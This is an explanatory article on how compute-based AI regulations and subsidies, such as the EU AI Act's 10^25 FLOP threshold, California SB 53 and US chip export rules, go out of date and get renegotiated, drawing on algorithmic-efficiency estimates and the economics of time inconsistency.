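# Renegotiating AI rules and subsidies tied to computing power when costs or capabilities change

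## What are compute-linked AI rules and subsidies, and how can they be renegotiated?

Compute-linked AI rules are laws and regulations whose reach depends on an amount of computing power, or on a sum of money that stands in for it. Some put duties on developers whose models took more than a stated number of arithmetic operations to train. Others restrict the export of chips above a stated speed. Compute-linked subsidies are payments for chips, data centres or computing time. Computing prices and AI methods change quickly, so governments come under pressure to revise the terms of both rules and subsidies, and how they do so matters to companies that planned around the old terms.

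### Training compute and the case for using it

The basic unit of compute is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, a single arithmetic step such as one multiplication. A model's training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train it. This is easy to confuse with a chip's speed, which engineers measure in FLOP per second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, compares training compute to the distance a car has travelled, which makes the chip's performance the car's speed.

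*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives a worked example. An Nvidia A100 chip has a peak speed of 312 trillion FLOP per second, so it can perform about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. At peak speed, ten thousand of these chips would take a little over five weeks to reach 10^25 FLOP, the threshold in the European Union's AI Act, and about a year to reach 10^26, the figure in the laws of California and New York. Real training runs take longer because chips run below peak speed.

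Lawmakers worry about what a model can do, but these rules count the operations used to train it, mainly because nobody can test a model that does not exist yet. A developer can estimate training compute in advance from the model's design and the amount of data, and has to do so anyway to budget for chips. A cloud provider can check the figure without seeing the code or the data. A developer who uses less compute to stay under the threshold will generally get a weaker model. Training runs that use more compute also cost more. Heim and Koessler estimate that the chips for a run of 10^25 operations cost about $7 million, and those for a run of 10^26 about $70 million, assuming an optimistic rental price, so a high threshold exempts most university groups and small firms.

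The connection to danger is looser, as Heim and Koessler concede. More training compute lowers a model's loss, the measured error of its predictions, along fairly regular curves called scaling laws. Lower loss usually brings more capability, but not smoothly. Early versions of OpenAI's language model GPT-3 could barely do arithmetic until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, when their scores jumped. More capability tends to bring more risk, though how much depends on who wants to misuse the model and how well society can defend itself. Because each of these links is imperfect, compute is "a very crude proxy for risk". It gets cruder as algorithmic efficiency improves, meaning that developers get more capability from the same amount of compute.

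Heim and Koessler therefore want the threshold to act as an initial filter. A developer whose model crosses it should have to notify the regulator and test the model, and the safeguards required should then depend on the test results. The case for using compute this way is much stronger than the case for using it to ban models, because the developer of a harmless model that crosses the threshold only has to do some testing and paperwork. Missing a dangerous model is a worse error, and a compute threshold cannot rule it out because such a model may fall below it.

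Lawmakers also have to decide which computing counts toward a threshold. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, the large first run in which a model learns from broad data, because in the figures they had in 2024 later fine-tuning usually added about 1%. That argument weakens if developers use more compute in the later stages. California and New York also count fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) would add the compute behind any "teacher" model whose outputs the developer used to train a smaller one. Otherwise a company could use most of its compute on the teacher and report only what it used to train the smaller model. A model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP of pre-training and 2 × 10^25 of later training stays under a 10^26 threshold if only pre-training counts, but exceeds it under California's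 method.

### Four kinds of instrument

The EU's AI Act contains the best-known threshold on training compute. Under *Article 51*, as published by the AI Act Service Desk, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" and therefore systemic risk. Its provider must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The provider can also try to show that the model poses no systemic risk, which is consistent with using the threshold as an initial filter.

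Laws that set compute thresholds often set revenue thresholds too, which reflect a company's capacity to comply rather than what a given model can do. California's SB 53, reproduced in the AI law database AGORA (2025), covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Its heavier duties, such as publishing and following a plan for managing catastrophic risk, apply only to developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same two thresholds, and National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026) lists the duties that depend on each.

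A rule can also set a threshold on the cost of training a model. An earlier version of the New York law covered only models that exceeded both 10^26 operations and $100 million in compute costs, according to the National Law Review. The amended text from the New York State Senate has no cost test. As chips get cheaper, a fixed sum buys more computing, so a fixed cost threshold corresponds to a higher compute threshold over time. Cost and compute can also diverge because of the training data a developer uses. Casper and colleagues point out that machine-generated data is cheap but takes a lot of computing, while data written by people is expensive and takes none. They recommend separate triggers for cost and compute so that a developer cannot avoid both by switching from one kind of data to the other.

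Limits on chip performance apply to the hardware before anyone trains a model on it. The United States measures chips for export control by total processing performance (TPP), roughly the peak trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of each operation. Nvidia's A100 has a TPP of 312 × 16, or about 5,000. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control agency, changed its rule for sales to China and Macau of chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, such as Nvidia's H200 (Federal Register, 2026). BIS now reviews these sales case by case if the exporter meets certain conditions, instead of presuming denial.

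A second BIS rule, of November 2026, covers the combined computing power of many chips. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a supplier needs a licence if it knows that covered chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives more than 12,000,000 TPP of access to a company headquartered in China, Macau or another country on a US restricted list. Roughly 570 chips at the January limit would reach that threshold. Both rules concern speed and don't cap the total compute of a training run, which a buyer can increase by running the same chips for longer.

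Subsidies are the fourth kind. They can take the form of grants, tax credits or free computing time. In California, SB 53 set up a consortium to design CalCompute, which a California Legislature (2025) analysis describes as a public cloud platform for AI research. The consortium must report by 1 January 2027 and then dissolves. PolicyRisk notes that the whole section operates only if the Legislature funds it. California has so far promised researchers very little, so it can change its plans easily. A subsidy is harder to change once a company has built a data centre around it.

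### What counts as renegotiation

Renegotiation here means any change to the terms of a rule or subsidy after others have relied on them, including changes that a government imposes without bargaining. A legislature renegotiates a rule if it changes the threshold, changes how computing power is counted, or adds duties for everyone above the threshold. A company also takes on new duties when its revenue grows past $500 million, but that is not renegotiation because nobody has changed the terms.

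Investors care most about whether a change is prospective, applying only to future projects or models, or retroactive, reducing what existing projects were promised or adding duties to them. The EU's AI Act has an example of prospective change, though it doesn't involve the Act's compute threshold. In 2026, lawmakers postponed the rules for high-risk systems, such as software for recruitment or credit scoring. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that most systems already on the market when those rules start to apply come under them only if their design later changes significantly. Leaving existing products under the old terms is called grandfathering.

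The November export rule reaches further back, to chips already installed in foreign data centres. These can need a new authorisation if the operator begins to use them for restricted customers. The law firm Katten, in *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), advised operators to check whether current arrangements would need a licence within a 90-day transition period. The rule changes the terms of an investment the data centre's owner has already made, though a lawyer might hesitate to call it "retroactive" because nobody faces punishment for a sale that was lawful last year.

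Revisions also tighten or loosen a rule or subsidy. Raising a threshold loosens a rule because fewer models, firms or chips come under it, while lowering a payment or making a condition stricter tightens a subsidy. Within a year, BIS loosened its rules in January and tightened them in November. The November document also loosened controls by repealing the AI Diffusion Rule, an earlier set of worldwide chip controls that BIS had already said it would not enforce.

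Finally, some laws set out in advance who may change a compute threshold and on what grounds. In the EU, the Commission can amend the 10^25 figure by delegated act, a measure that changes limited parts of a law and that Parliament or the Council can block. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions in SB 53 every year, starting by 1 January 2027. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the department can recommend updates, but only the Legislature can make them. New York has a similar arrangement from 2028. The office that runs the law can consider additional reporting requirements by regulation, but the 10^26 figure is set in the statute.

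Other changes come without a timetable. The November export rule took effect on 19 November, the day it was published, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), and BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027. The agency acted within its ordinary powers, but the affected companies had no date or formula they could have used to anticipate the change.

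| Instrument | Number | Who can change it | Procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | Over 10^25 FLOP of training compute | European Commission | Delegated act, subject to objection by Parliament or Council |
| California SB 53 | Over 10^26 operations; over $500 million revenue for the heavier duties | State Legislature | New legislation, with yearly recommendations from the Department of Technology |
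| New York RAISE Act | Over 10^26 operations; over $500 million revenue for the heavier duties | State Legislature | New legislation, with yearly recommendations from a state office from 2028 |
| US chip export rule, January 2026 | Case-by-case review below 21,000 TPP and 6,500 GB/s | BIS | New rule, with no fixed timetable |
| US remote-access rule, November 2026 | Over 12,000,000 aggregate TPP | BIS | New rule, with no fixed timetable |
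| CalCompute | No fixed sum | State Legislature | Budget decision |

### Maintenance and retreat

One side may see a revision as an overdue update and the other as a surrender. Sometimes one side is right. A revision is an update if it restores a rule's original purpose after the technology has changed, and a surrender if it abandons that purpose. To help tell which it is, negotiators can state the purpose and check whether the revised number serves it better than the old one.

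The test is unusually easy to apply to California's SB 53, because the law gives a purpose for each definition. "Frontier model" is meant to cover the most advanced models at a given date, and "large frontier developer" is meant to cover well-resourced companies. If in a few years the leading models take 10^28 operations to train and dozens of small firms have passed 10^26, raising the threshold would keep the law true to those purposes. If the purpose were instead to catch every model able to help someone make a biological weapon, the same increase would weaken the law, since better algorithms bring that capability within reach of smaller training runs. The Legislature's findings acknowledge that models behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks, and that new legislation may then be needed.

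The EU threshold is also meant to be relative. The Commission is to amend it when necessary to "reflect the state of the art", and the Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. Heim and Koessler infer that the number should move with the frontier. They are more doubtful about one of Article 51's grounds for revision, increased hardware efficiency. Cheaper computing lets more developers afford a model of 10^25 FLOP, but it doesn't change how dangerous such a model is. If the Commission raised the threshold for that reason, it would spare smaller developers a burden but accept more risk. That may be sensible, but it is a different purpose from tracking dangerous capability.

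Export controls are harder to judge. When BIS (2026) announced the January loosening, it quoted its head, Jeffrey Kessler: "Export controls should evolve with changes in technology, while protecting national security." His statement presents the change as maintenance. Selling China a chip that American firms have moved beyond might be consistent with controls meant to preserve an American lead, but it looks like retreat if the controls are meant to limit how much computing power China can assemble. The test can't determine which purpose is right. The purpose has to come from the record of the original rule, because the test is of little use if a government may supply a new purpose along with the new number.

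Maintenance can still burden those who relied on the old terms. BIS (2026) presented the November rule as a way to stop companies from getting round existing restrictions by renting chips in third countries. If that description is accurate, the rule is maintenance, yet it puts new duties on data centres that are already running. The two distinctions conflict more sharply for subsidies. When chips become cheaper, a government can pay new projects less for the same computing power, which serves the original purpose. Cutting the payments owed to a finished project also saves money, but if the subsidy was partly meant to persuade someone to build, the cut makes the next offer less persuasive.

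A legislature can also retreat from a rule by doing nothing. If the California Legislature never acts on the recommendations it receives, the 10^26 threshold will stay in the statute, but the companies it covers will increasingly differ from those the drafters had in mind.

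## How quickly does a fixed compute threshold go out of date?

A fixed compute threshold can be wrong by a factor of ten within one to two years. If lawmakers want to cover every model with a given capability, 10^25 FLOP will soon be too high, because developers keep learning to reach that capability with less compute. The same number will become too low for covering only the leading models, because the largest training runs keep growing. Chip prices and the compute that developers use after pre-training also affect how quickly a threshold goes out of date.

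### Algorithmic efficiency

Researchers usually express gains in algorithmic efficiency as a yearly factor. A factor of 3 means a developer can reach the same capability a year later with a third of the training compute. At that rate, a training run that needed 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips in 2022 would need about 1,000 two years later, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). Published estimates of the yearly factor range from 3 to 60, according to Barnett's *The Closing Window* (2026).

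The estimate of 3 dates from 2024, when Anson Ho of the research organisation Epoch AI and several coauthors studied the pre-training of language models from 2012 to 2023. Extending that work is hard because models master most tests within a few years, so no single test covers a long period. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got round this by combining the scores of 179 models on 38 tests into one capability scale. They then assumed that capability C depends on training compute F as follows:

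C = k ln F + b

Here k is the return to extra compute and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of exp(Δb/k). The estimate of k comes from three families of Meta's Llama models, since models within a family share the same methods and differ mainly in compute. With an average k of 0.168 and a Δb of 0.297, the yearly factor is about 6. But because k is in the exponent, small errors in k change this factor a lot. The three families gave central estimates of 4, 5 and 20 for the yearly factor, and including statistical error widens the range to between 1 and 50.

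The estimate of 60× comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Scher used a published index that averages ten tests. For each score level, he found the models that had reached it with less compute than any earlier model and fitted a line through them. A weighted average of the slopes gave about 60× a year, and the median gave 16×. Scher expected 20× for the following year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×.

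*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* also appeared on the forum LessWrong, where a critic pointed out that its results for different score levels ranged from about 1× to more than 19,000× per year, a spread that casts doubt on the method. The critic also suspected that two unusually inefficient models, Llama 3.1-405B and xAI's Grok 3, had produced the overall result. Scher reran the analysis without them. The average fell to 44× and the median stayed at 16×, and the critic withdrew that second objection. The median is the safer figure because a few extreme results hardly change it.

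The estimates disagree partly because they measure different things. Scher measured catch-up, or how little compute a follower needs to match what someone else has already done. Followers have an advantage because they can train on the outputs of the leader's model, and Scher's figures also include gains from post-training, which the 2024 estimate left out. A threshold meant to catch a capability wherever it appears has to keep pace with catch-up, so 3 is probably too low for that purpose, as even Scher's critic agreed.

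In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Ho's best guess was that training becomes 10 times more compute-efficient each year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50, but Ho said this guess might change from one day to the next. A direct comparison of two models suggests a slower rate of 2 to 5 times a year. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but did much better on a test of general knowledge. In October 2026, Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* still found that estimates differed by an order of magnitude.

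### Larger training runs and cheaper chips

Estimates of frontier training compute vary much less. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, or roughly 10,000 times in all. Developers use more and better chips and run them for longer. Training costs have grown more slowly, at 3.5 times a year. The fivefold figure is a long-run average, though, and Ho remarked in February that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute.

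Epoch AI calculates chip performance per dollar by dividing the performance buyers get each quarter by what they spend, in constant 2025 dollars. This has risen about 49% a year since 2023. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* used an older figure of about 30%. The growth has been uneven, with performance per dollar hardly changing until mid-2024, then roughly doubling as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Over a longer period, Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar* compares Nvidia's P100 of 2016 with its recent GB300, which costs about 5.5 times as much but does roughly 200 times the work.

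Costs can also rise when demand outruns production. High-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, the process that joins memory and processor in one unit, were the bottlenecks in AI chip production in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Demand for AI chips still exceeded supply in November 2026, and Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on compute at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter, growing fourfold a year. Shortages push up rents for chips already in use, even while each new generation offers more performance for the money. An operation didn't necessarily cost more in 2026 than in 2025, but the shortages make it risky to write a steady 49% into a rule.

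### Compute used after pre-training

Since late 2024, developers have relied heavily on reinforcement learning, a form of post-training, to produce reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Epoch AI's capability index, which uses the method of Ho and colleagues, has risen by 14 points a year at the frontier since the first of these models appeared, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. One estimate that Ho cites suggests that reasoning initially cut the training compute needed for a given score on science and mathematics tests to roughly a tenth. Nobody has a reliable estimate of how fast post-training compute is growing, because developers publish too little about it.

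A law that counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, as California's does, covers some of this, but not inference, the computing done each time someone uses a finished model. Reasoning models do better when they run for longer, so a user can get more capability from a model without adding to its training compute.

Running models is also getting cheaper. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of reaching a given test score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. For open models, it attributed a factor of about 3 a year to better algorithms, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. More recently, Epoch AI's *Publications* reported that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew by a factor of 4.6 in a year, while computing capacity grew by a factor of 2.6.

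Barnett warns that governments may have to monitor inference if it can make a permitted model dangerous. If this takes a great deal of computing, only large clusters could supply it, and a government could monitor them. But a law that covers only training compute would still miss this inference. Inference affects a threshold meant to catch a capability in the same way as better algorithms, by making models below the threshold more capable.

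### Opposite revisions

Let T0 be today's threshold and T(t) the threshold t years from now. If developers need a times less compute each year for the same capability, a regulator who wants to keep catching that capability has to lower the threshold:

T(t) = T0 / a^t

If the largest training run grows by a factor of g each year, a regulator who wants to stay the same distance behind it has to raise the threshold:

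T(t) = T0 · g^t

If T0 = 10^25, a = 3 and g = 4.5, then after three years the first formula gives 10^25 / 27, or about 3.7 × 10^23, and the second gives 10^25 × 91, or about 9.1 × 10^26. These differ by a factor of (a · g)^t, here about 2,500. The product a · g is the yearly growth in what researchers call effective compute, which is the frontier's training compute adjusted for better methods. The thresholds needed for the two purposes therefore diverge faster when training runs grow faster or algorithms improve faster.

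A regulator might instead want to exempt anyone who spends less than a certain sum. If a dollar buys p times as many operations each year, the threshold that keeps the sum constant is:

T(t) = T0 · p^t

With p = 1.49, the threshold rises to only about 3.3 × 10^25 in three years. If chip rents instead rose by a fifth, a fixed budget would buy a sixth less compute, and the threshold would have to fall from 10^25 to about 8.3 × 10^24.

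| What the regulator holds constant | Yearly factor | 10^25 becomes, after three years | Time until the old number is wrong tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | a = 3 | 3.7 × 10^23 | 25 months |
| Capability | a = 10 | 10^22 | 12 months |
| Capability | a = 60 | 4.6 × 10^19 | 7 months |
| Distance from the largest run | g = 4.5 | 9.1 × 10^26 | 18 months |
| Distance from the largest run | g = 5 | 1.25 × 10^27 | 17 months |
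| Training cost | p = 1.49 | 3.3 × 10^25 | Nearly 6 years |

A regulator could follow the frontier with some confidence, since the two estimates of g produce nearly the same result. The results for capability span almost four orders of magnitude, and the lowest, 4.6 × 10^19 operations, is hard to believe because a single A100 chip at peak speed performs that many in under two days.

The formula probably goes wrong because it assumes that better methods help small training runs as much as large ones. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested that assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). Earlier work had found that language models became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues trained small models with and without the main innovations of the period, and could account for a gain of less than 10 times at that scale. Most of the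 rest came from replacing an older design, the LSTM, with the Transformer, and the benefit of that change grows with compute. The Transformer needed about 8 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times less to reach a higher level.

These experiments used less than 10^18 FLOP, and the conclusions about large models are extrapolated to around 10^23. They also provide little evidence about the effect of better training data, which Ho thinks explains much of the recent progress. Still, they are a good reason not to divide a threshold by the same factor every year. A regulator who wants to hold capability constant would have to test what small models can do.

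Lowering the threshold would also cover many more developers. Epoch AI had identified at least 324 models above 10^23 FLOP by May 2025. A threshold of 3.7 × 10^23 would cover many of them, including some from the smaller developers that a high threshold is meant to exempt.

### How many models a fixed threshold covers

If a compute threshold stays fixed, more models cross it each year. Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast how many in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*. They assumed that the total compute available for AI would grow about 4.1 times a year, with 40% of it going to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in the two years after that. They divided this training compute among models of different sizes in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023, when models within a factor of ten of the largest used about 90% of training compute. They assumed that the largest model each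 year would use between 5% and 50% of the total. They ran the calculation 1,000 times, varying the uncertain inputs.

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count: A Forecast to 2028* forecasts between 103 and 306 models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, with a median of 165. For models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, it forecasts between 45 and 148, with a median of 81. Both ranges are 90% intervals.

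They also estimated how many models would fall under a threshold tied to the largest run to date, an approach used in some proposals for indexed thresholds. If the rule covered every new model with at least a tenth of that run's compute, the median estimate would stay between 14 and 16 models a year from 2025 to 2028. The 90% intervals are wide, ranging from 6 to 35 models across those years, but show no strong trend.

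The two results are closer than they look, because the 165 is a running total and the 14 to 16 are yearly additions. Converted to yearly additions, the medians imply about 22 new models above 10^25 in 2025 and about 48 in 2028. A regulator with a fixed threshold would therefore face about twice as many new models in 2028 as in 2025, on top of all the older ones still in use. That is a smaller problem than it looks from the running total, but it would still noticeably add to the workload of an office with a fixed staff.

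Kumar and Manning checked their method against the years 2020 to 2023, and every observed count fell inside their 90% intervals. This is only limited support, because they had used data from the same years to build the method and the intervals are wide. For models above 10^23 FLOP in 2023, the interval was 36 to 128 and the observed count was 54. The Epoch AI database they used includes only notable models, so the true totals are probably higher, but the number of models that the EU regulates could be lower, since some never reach the European market.

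Epoch AI's counts so far fit Kumar and Manning's forecast, which had a median of 45 models at or above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2025. Epoch AI lists 33 models that probably reached that threshold and 22 more that it could not rule out. The newest of the 33 is from mid-2025, so the list cannot yet test Kumar and Manning's median of 77 for the end of 2026. For the 10^26 threshold, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models by the start of 2027, close to Kumar and Manning's 24, and more than 200 by 2030. Its projections for 2027 ranged from 10 in the cautious scenario to 80 in the aggressive one. The two forecasts draw on the same database, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between forecasts based on separate data.

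It is also hard for an outsider to tell which models are above the threshold. Epoch AI rates its compute estimate as high-precision for only 9 of the 33 models. For many of the others, it estimated compute from test scores, a method that is off by a factor of 2.2 on average. A regulator would have to rely mostly on what developers report.

### Whether any number can work

The computer scientist Sara Hooker objects that compute tracks risk too loosely for any threshold to separate dangerous models from safe ones. If she is right, updating the threshold more often won't help much, because the new number will have the same fault. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, likewise calls it "problematic" to assume that the EU threshold separates high-risk systems from lower-risk ones.

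Some of Scher's data support the objection. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in September 2025, took an estimated 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train, less than half the EU threshold, and scored 65.9 on the index that Scher used. Seven months earlier, Grok 3 had been the first model in the data to reach 45, and it took about 120 times as much compute. Grok 3 may have been unusually inefficient, so the comparison may overstate DeepSeek's advantage. Even so, a regulator that chose which models to test by compute alone would have tested Grok 3 and missed the more capable DeepSeek model.

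Heim and Koessler reply that compute only has to serve as a first filter before testing. Dangerous models below the threshold are never tested, so the filter also relies on the assumption that dangerous capabilities appear first in the largest training runs. If that holds, a regulator who tests the largest models would learn of a new danger before others could reproduce it with much less compute. The table gives a rough idea of how much warning the regulator would have. If a capability first appears in a model trained with 10^26 FLOP and a is 10, other developers can reach it with 10^25 FLOP a year later. If a is 3, they need about two years, and if a is 60, they need seven months.

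Hooker's objection is therefore strongest against a law that keeps the same threshold for years and relies on it to catch every dangerous model. It is weaker against a threshold that rises with the compute used to train frontier models and ensures that someone tests the leading models first, provided the government can act on any warning from those tests before smaller developers catch up.

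## Why do governments change terms they once promised to keep?

Changing technology is one reason to revise a rule or subsidy. A government can also have a reason to break a promise simply because a company has relied on it. The government offers a subsidy to persuade a company to build a facility, and once the company has built it, the government can stop paying and still have the facility. Companies foresee this, so they ask for more money or invest less. With rules, the pressure is usually to change the terms in companies' favor, because companies that expect a government to relax a standard put off preparing for it.

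### Time inconsistency

Economists call this problem time inconsistency. The policy that is best to announce is no longer the best to carry out once others have acted on it. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) gives the example of houses on a flood plain. A government would prefer that nobody built there, so it might announce that it will not pay for dams. But once the houses exist, protecting them is worth the cost. People who foresee this build there anyway, and the government then pays for the dams. Patents raise the same problem. Once an invention exists, society would gain from letting everyone copy it, but a government that allowed this would get fewer inventions in the future.

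Kydland and Prescott, whose work on the problem helped win them the 2004 Nobel Prize in economics, stated it for two periods. The government sets policies π1 and π2, people make choices x1 and x2, and S measures social welfare. By the time the government sets π2, people have already chosen x1, so the government picks the π2 that satisfies:

∂S/∂π2 + (∂S/∂x2)(∂x2/∂π2) = 0

A government that could bind itself in advance would add a term for the effect of π2 on the earlier choice:

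∂S/∂π2 + (∂S/∂x2)(∂x2/∂π2) + (∂x1/∂π2)[∂S/∂x1 + (∂S/∂x2)(∂x2/∂x1)] = 0

The two conditions agree only if expectations about later policy (π2) don't affect earlier decisions (x1), or if that effect doesn't change welfare. A subsidy meant to persuade someone to build works entirely through this effect of expectations, which a government ignores if it decides afresh each year.

Governments can change terms they promised to keep without acting in bad faith or being short-sighted. Kydland and Prescott's policymaker considers the whole future and still ends up with a worse result. Stokey (2003) pointed out in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years* that the problem arises even in a society of identical households, where nobody's interests conflict.

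Kydland and Prescott also simulated a tax credit for investment. In each round, the government chose the best credit given how firms had been investing, firms adjusted to the new credit, and the government chose again. In one run, the economy did better for two rounds and got worse after the third. It settled in a state clearly worse than if the government had left the credit alone, and the difference was equivalent to missing the government's targets by about 10% on average. In another run, the swings grew with every round. These were illustrations with chosen parameters, so they don't show how often real subsidies go wrong this way, but they do show that repeated revision can do harm even if each revision looks like an improvement.

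### Sunk investments

Conflicting interests make governments more tempted to change terms. In a hold-up problem, one party makes an investment that it can't take elsewhere, and the other then demands better terms. The economist Raymond Vernon's 1971 book *Sovereignty at Bay* describes how this happens to multinational companies, a pattern known as the obsolescing bargain. Before a company invests, it can choose among countries, so governments compete to offer generous terms. Once it has invested, it has little choice but to stay, and the host government can raise taxes or add conditions.

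Foreign investors are better protected now. *Obsolescence of the Obsolescing Bargain* argues that international investment agreements let them refuse a renegotiation they don't want, so governments have to get the first contract right. The owner of a data centre is also partly protected because it can sell the chips while they are still worth something, though it can't move the building or the grid connection.

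A small example shows how doubt about a promise raises its price. Suppose a facility costs 100 to build and will earn 90 without support. The government offers a subsidy s, payable after construction, and the investor thinks there is a probability p that the government will withdraw it. An investor who cares only about the average outcome will build if:

90 + (1 − p)s ≥ 100, or s ≥ 10 / (1 − p)

If the investor is certain of being paid, a subsidy of 10 is enough. If the investor sees a 50% chance that the government won't pay, the subsidy has to be 20, and at 90% it has to be 100, the whole cost of the facility. When the investor's estimate is right, the government still pays only 10 on average, because it often pays nothing. But a government that intends to pay and can't convince an investor who sees a 50% chance of nonpayment spends 20 on a facility that it could have had for 10.

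Governments are also more tempted to withdraw a larger subsidy. Suppose the probability of withdrawal, p, equals s/30, so that a subsidy of 15 has an even chance of being withdrawn. The expected payment is then s(1 − s/30), which reaches its maximum of 7.5 at s = 15. The investor needs an expected payment of 10, so no subsidy will get the facility built.

If the government withdraws the subsidy, the owner loses 10 overall but will keep the facility running, because closing it would mean losing the 90 as well. The government therefore appears to lose nothing by withdrawing. If the owner could sell the equipment for 95, however, the owner would sell and the government would lose the facility. A government that wants more facilities also has less reason to withdraw, because the next investor will assume a higher p. This matters less once a programme is about to end anyway.

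### Withdrawal that affects only new projects

The example assumes that a government can stop paying for a finished project. In *Market and policy risk under different renewable electricity support schemes*, Boomsma and Linnerud (2015) modelled investors in power plants and found that the prospect of support ending slows investment if existing projects would lose it too, but speeds investment up if they would keep it.

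Nagy, Hagspiel and Kort (2021), in *Green capacity investment under subsidy withdrawal risk*, added the size of the investment. Their firm decides once when to build and how much capacity to install. It can sell its output at a price that rises with demand, X, which fluctuates randomly, and falls with its own capacity, K:

Price = X(1 − ηK)

The number η measures how much extra capacity depresses the price. Each unit of capacity costs κ, and the government pays a share θ of that cost at the moment of investment. In any short interval dt, there is a probability λdt that the government ends the subsidy for good. An earlier draft, Nagy and Kort (2018), in *The effects of possible policy withdrawal on investment timing and investment size*, gives the best capacity for a firm that builds while the subsidy is available:

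K = (1/2η)[1 − (1 − θ)κ(r − μ)/X]

Here r is the discount rate and μ is the growth rate of demand. When the firm fears losing the subsidy, it builds at a lower X instead of waiting for stronger demand. By the formula, a lower X also means a smaller facility.

The 2023 slides of Nagy, Fleten and colleagues, *Green Investment under Subsidy Retraction Risk*, include a case in which the subsidy covers 15% of the cost, demand grows 2% a year with a volatility of 10%, and the discount rate is 5%. Solving the model for that case, with κ = 10 and η = 0.05, gives these results:

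| Expected time until withdrawal | Demand at which the firm builds | Capacity |
|---|---|---|
| No risk of withdrawal | 0.77 | 6.7 |
| 10 years | 0.65 | 6.1 |
| 2 years | 0.58 | 5.6 |
| Subsidy already withdrawn | 0.90 | 6.7 |

A firm therefore builds a facility about a sixth smaller when it expects the subsidy to last two years than when the subsidy is certain to last. The slump after a withdrawal occurs because firms that missed the subsidy wait for much stronger demand, as the last row shows. In the slides, a firm that can expand in steps follows the same pattern, building more while the subsidy lasts and then slowing down.

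The smaller size matters because the firm in the model is a monopolist, which builds half of what would be best for society to keep its price up. Withdrawal risk makes the firm build even less. A larger subsidy does too, though it also makes the firm build sooner. Nagy and colleagues conclude that the higher the risk of withdrawal, the smaller the subsidy that maximises welfare. In the example of the facility that costs 100, the subsidy had to grow with the risk because the investor could lose it after building. The firm in this model receives the subsidy when it builds, so it can lose the money only by waiting.

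If a government only wants firms to invest soon, the best policy under the model seems to be to offer a subsidy and threaten to end it. Nagy and Kort recount that the economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck considered this idea in 1994. The government would introduce a tax credit and promise to remove it soon, with almost no chance of restoring it, but Dixit and Pindyck added that "the credibility of such a policy is open to doubt". Like a promise to keep a subsidy, a promise to end one may be broken. A government that still wants investment when the date comes will be tempted to extend the subsidy.

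The result also depends on how the government pays. A grant towards building a chip factory works like the subsidy in this model, but a guaranteed price for years of output does not. *Green investment under time-dependent subsidy retraction risk* (Hagspiel) studies a feed-in tariff, which is a guaranteed price per unit of renewable electricity. It finds that if the tariff is too low or has existed for too long, the firm does better to wait until the government ends it. For a premium on top of the market price, *Stepwise Green Investment under Policy Uncertainty* (Chronopoulos, Hagspiel and Fleten, 2016) finds that the risk of permanent withdrawal makes firms invest earlier but invest less. Nagy and Kort read those results as holding only while the risk is low, because a firm that thinks withdrawal is very likely would rather not risk operating without the premium.

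When many firms compete, a foreseeable end to a subsidy can set off a sudden rush of investment that lowers welfare, as Maoz and Ruble (2025) showed in *Competitive equilibrium, investment runs, and renewable energy subsidies*. The rush is smaller if the subsidy also ends for existing firms, because building early then gives them less protection. This weakens the case for grandfathering, but investors demand a higher subsidy if they think their payments could stop.

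### Gaps in contracts and hidden savings

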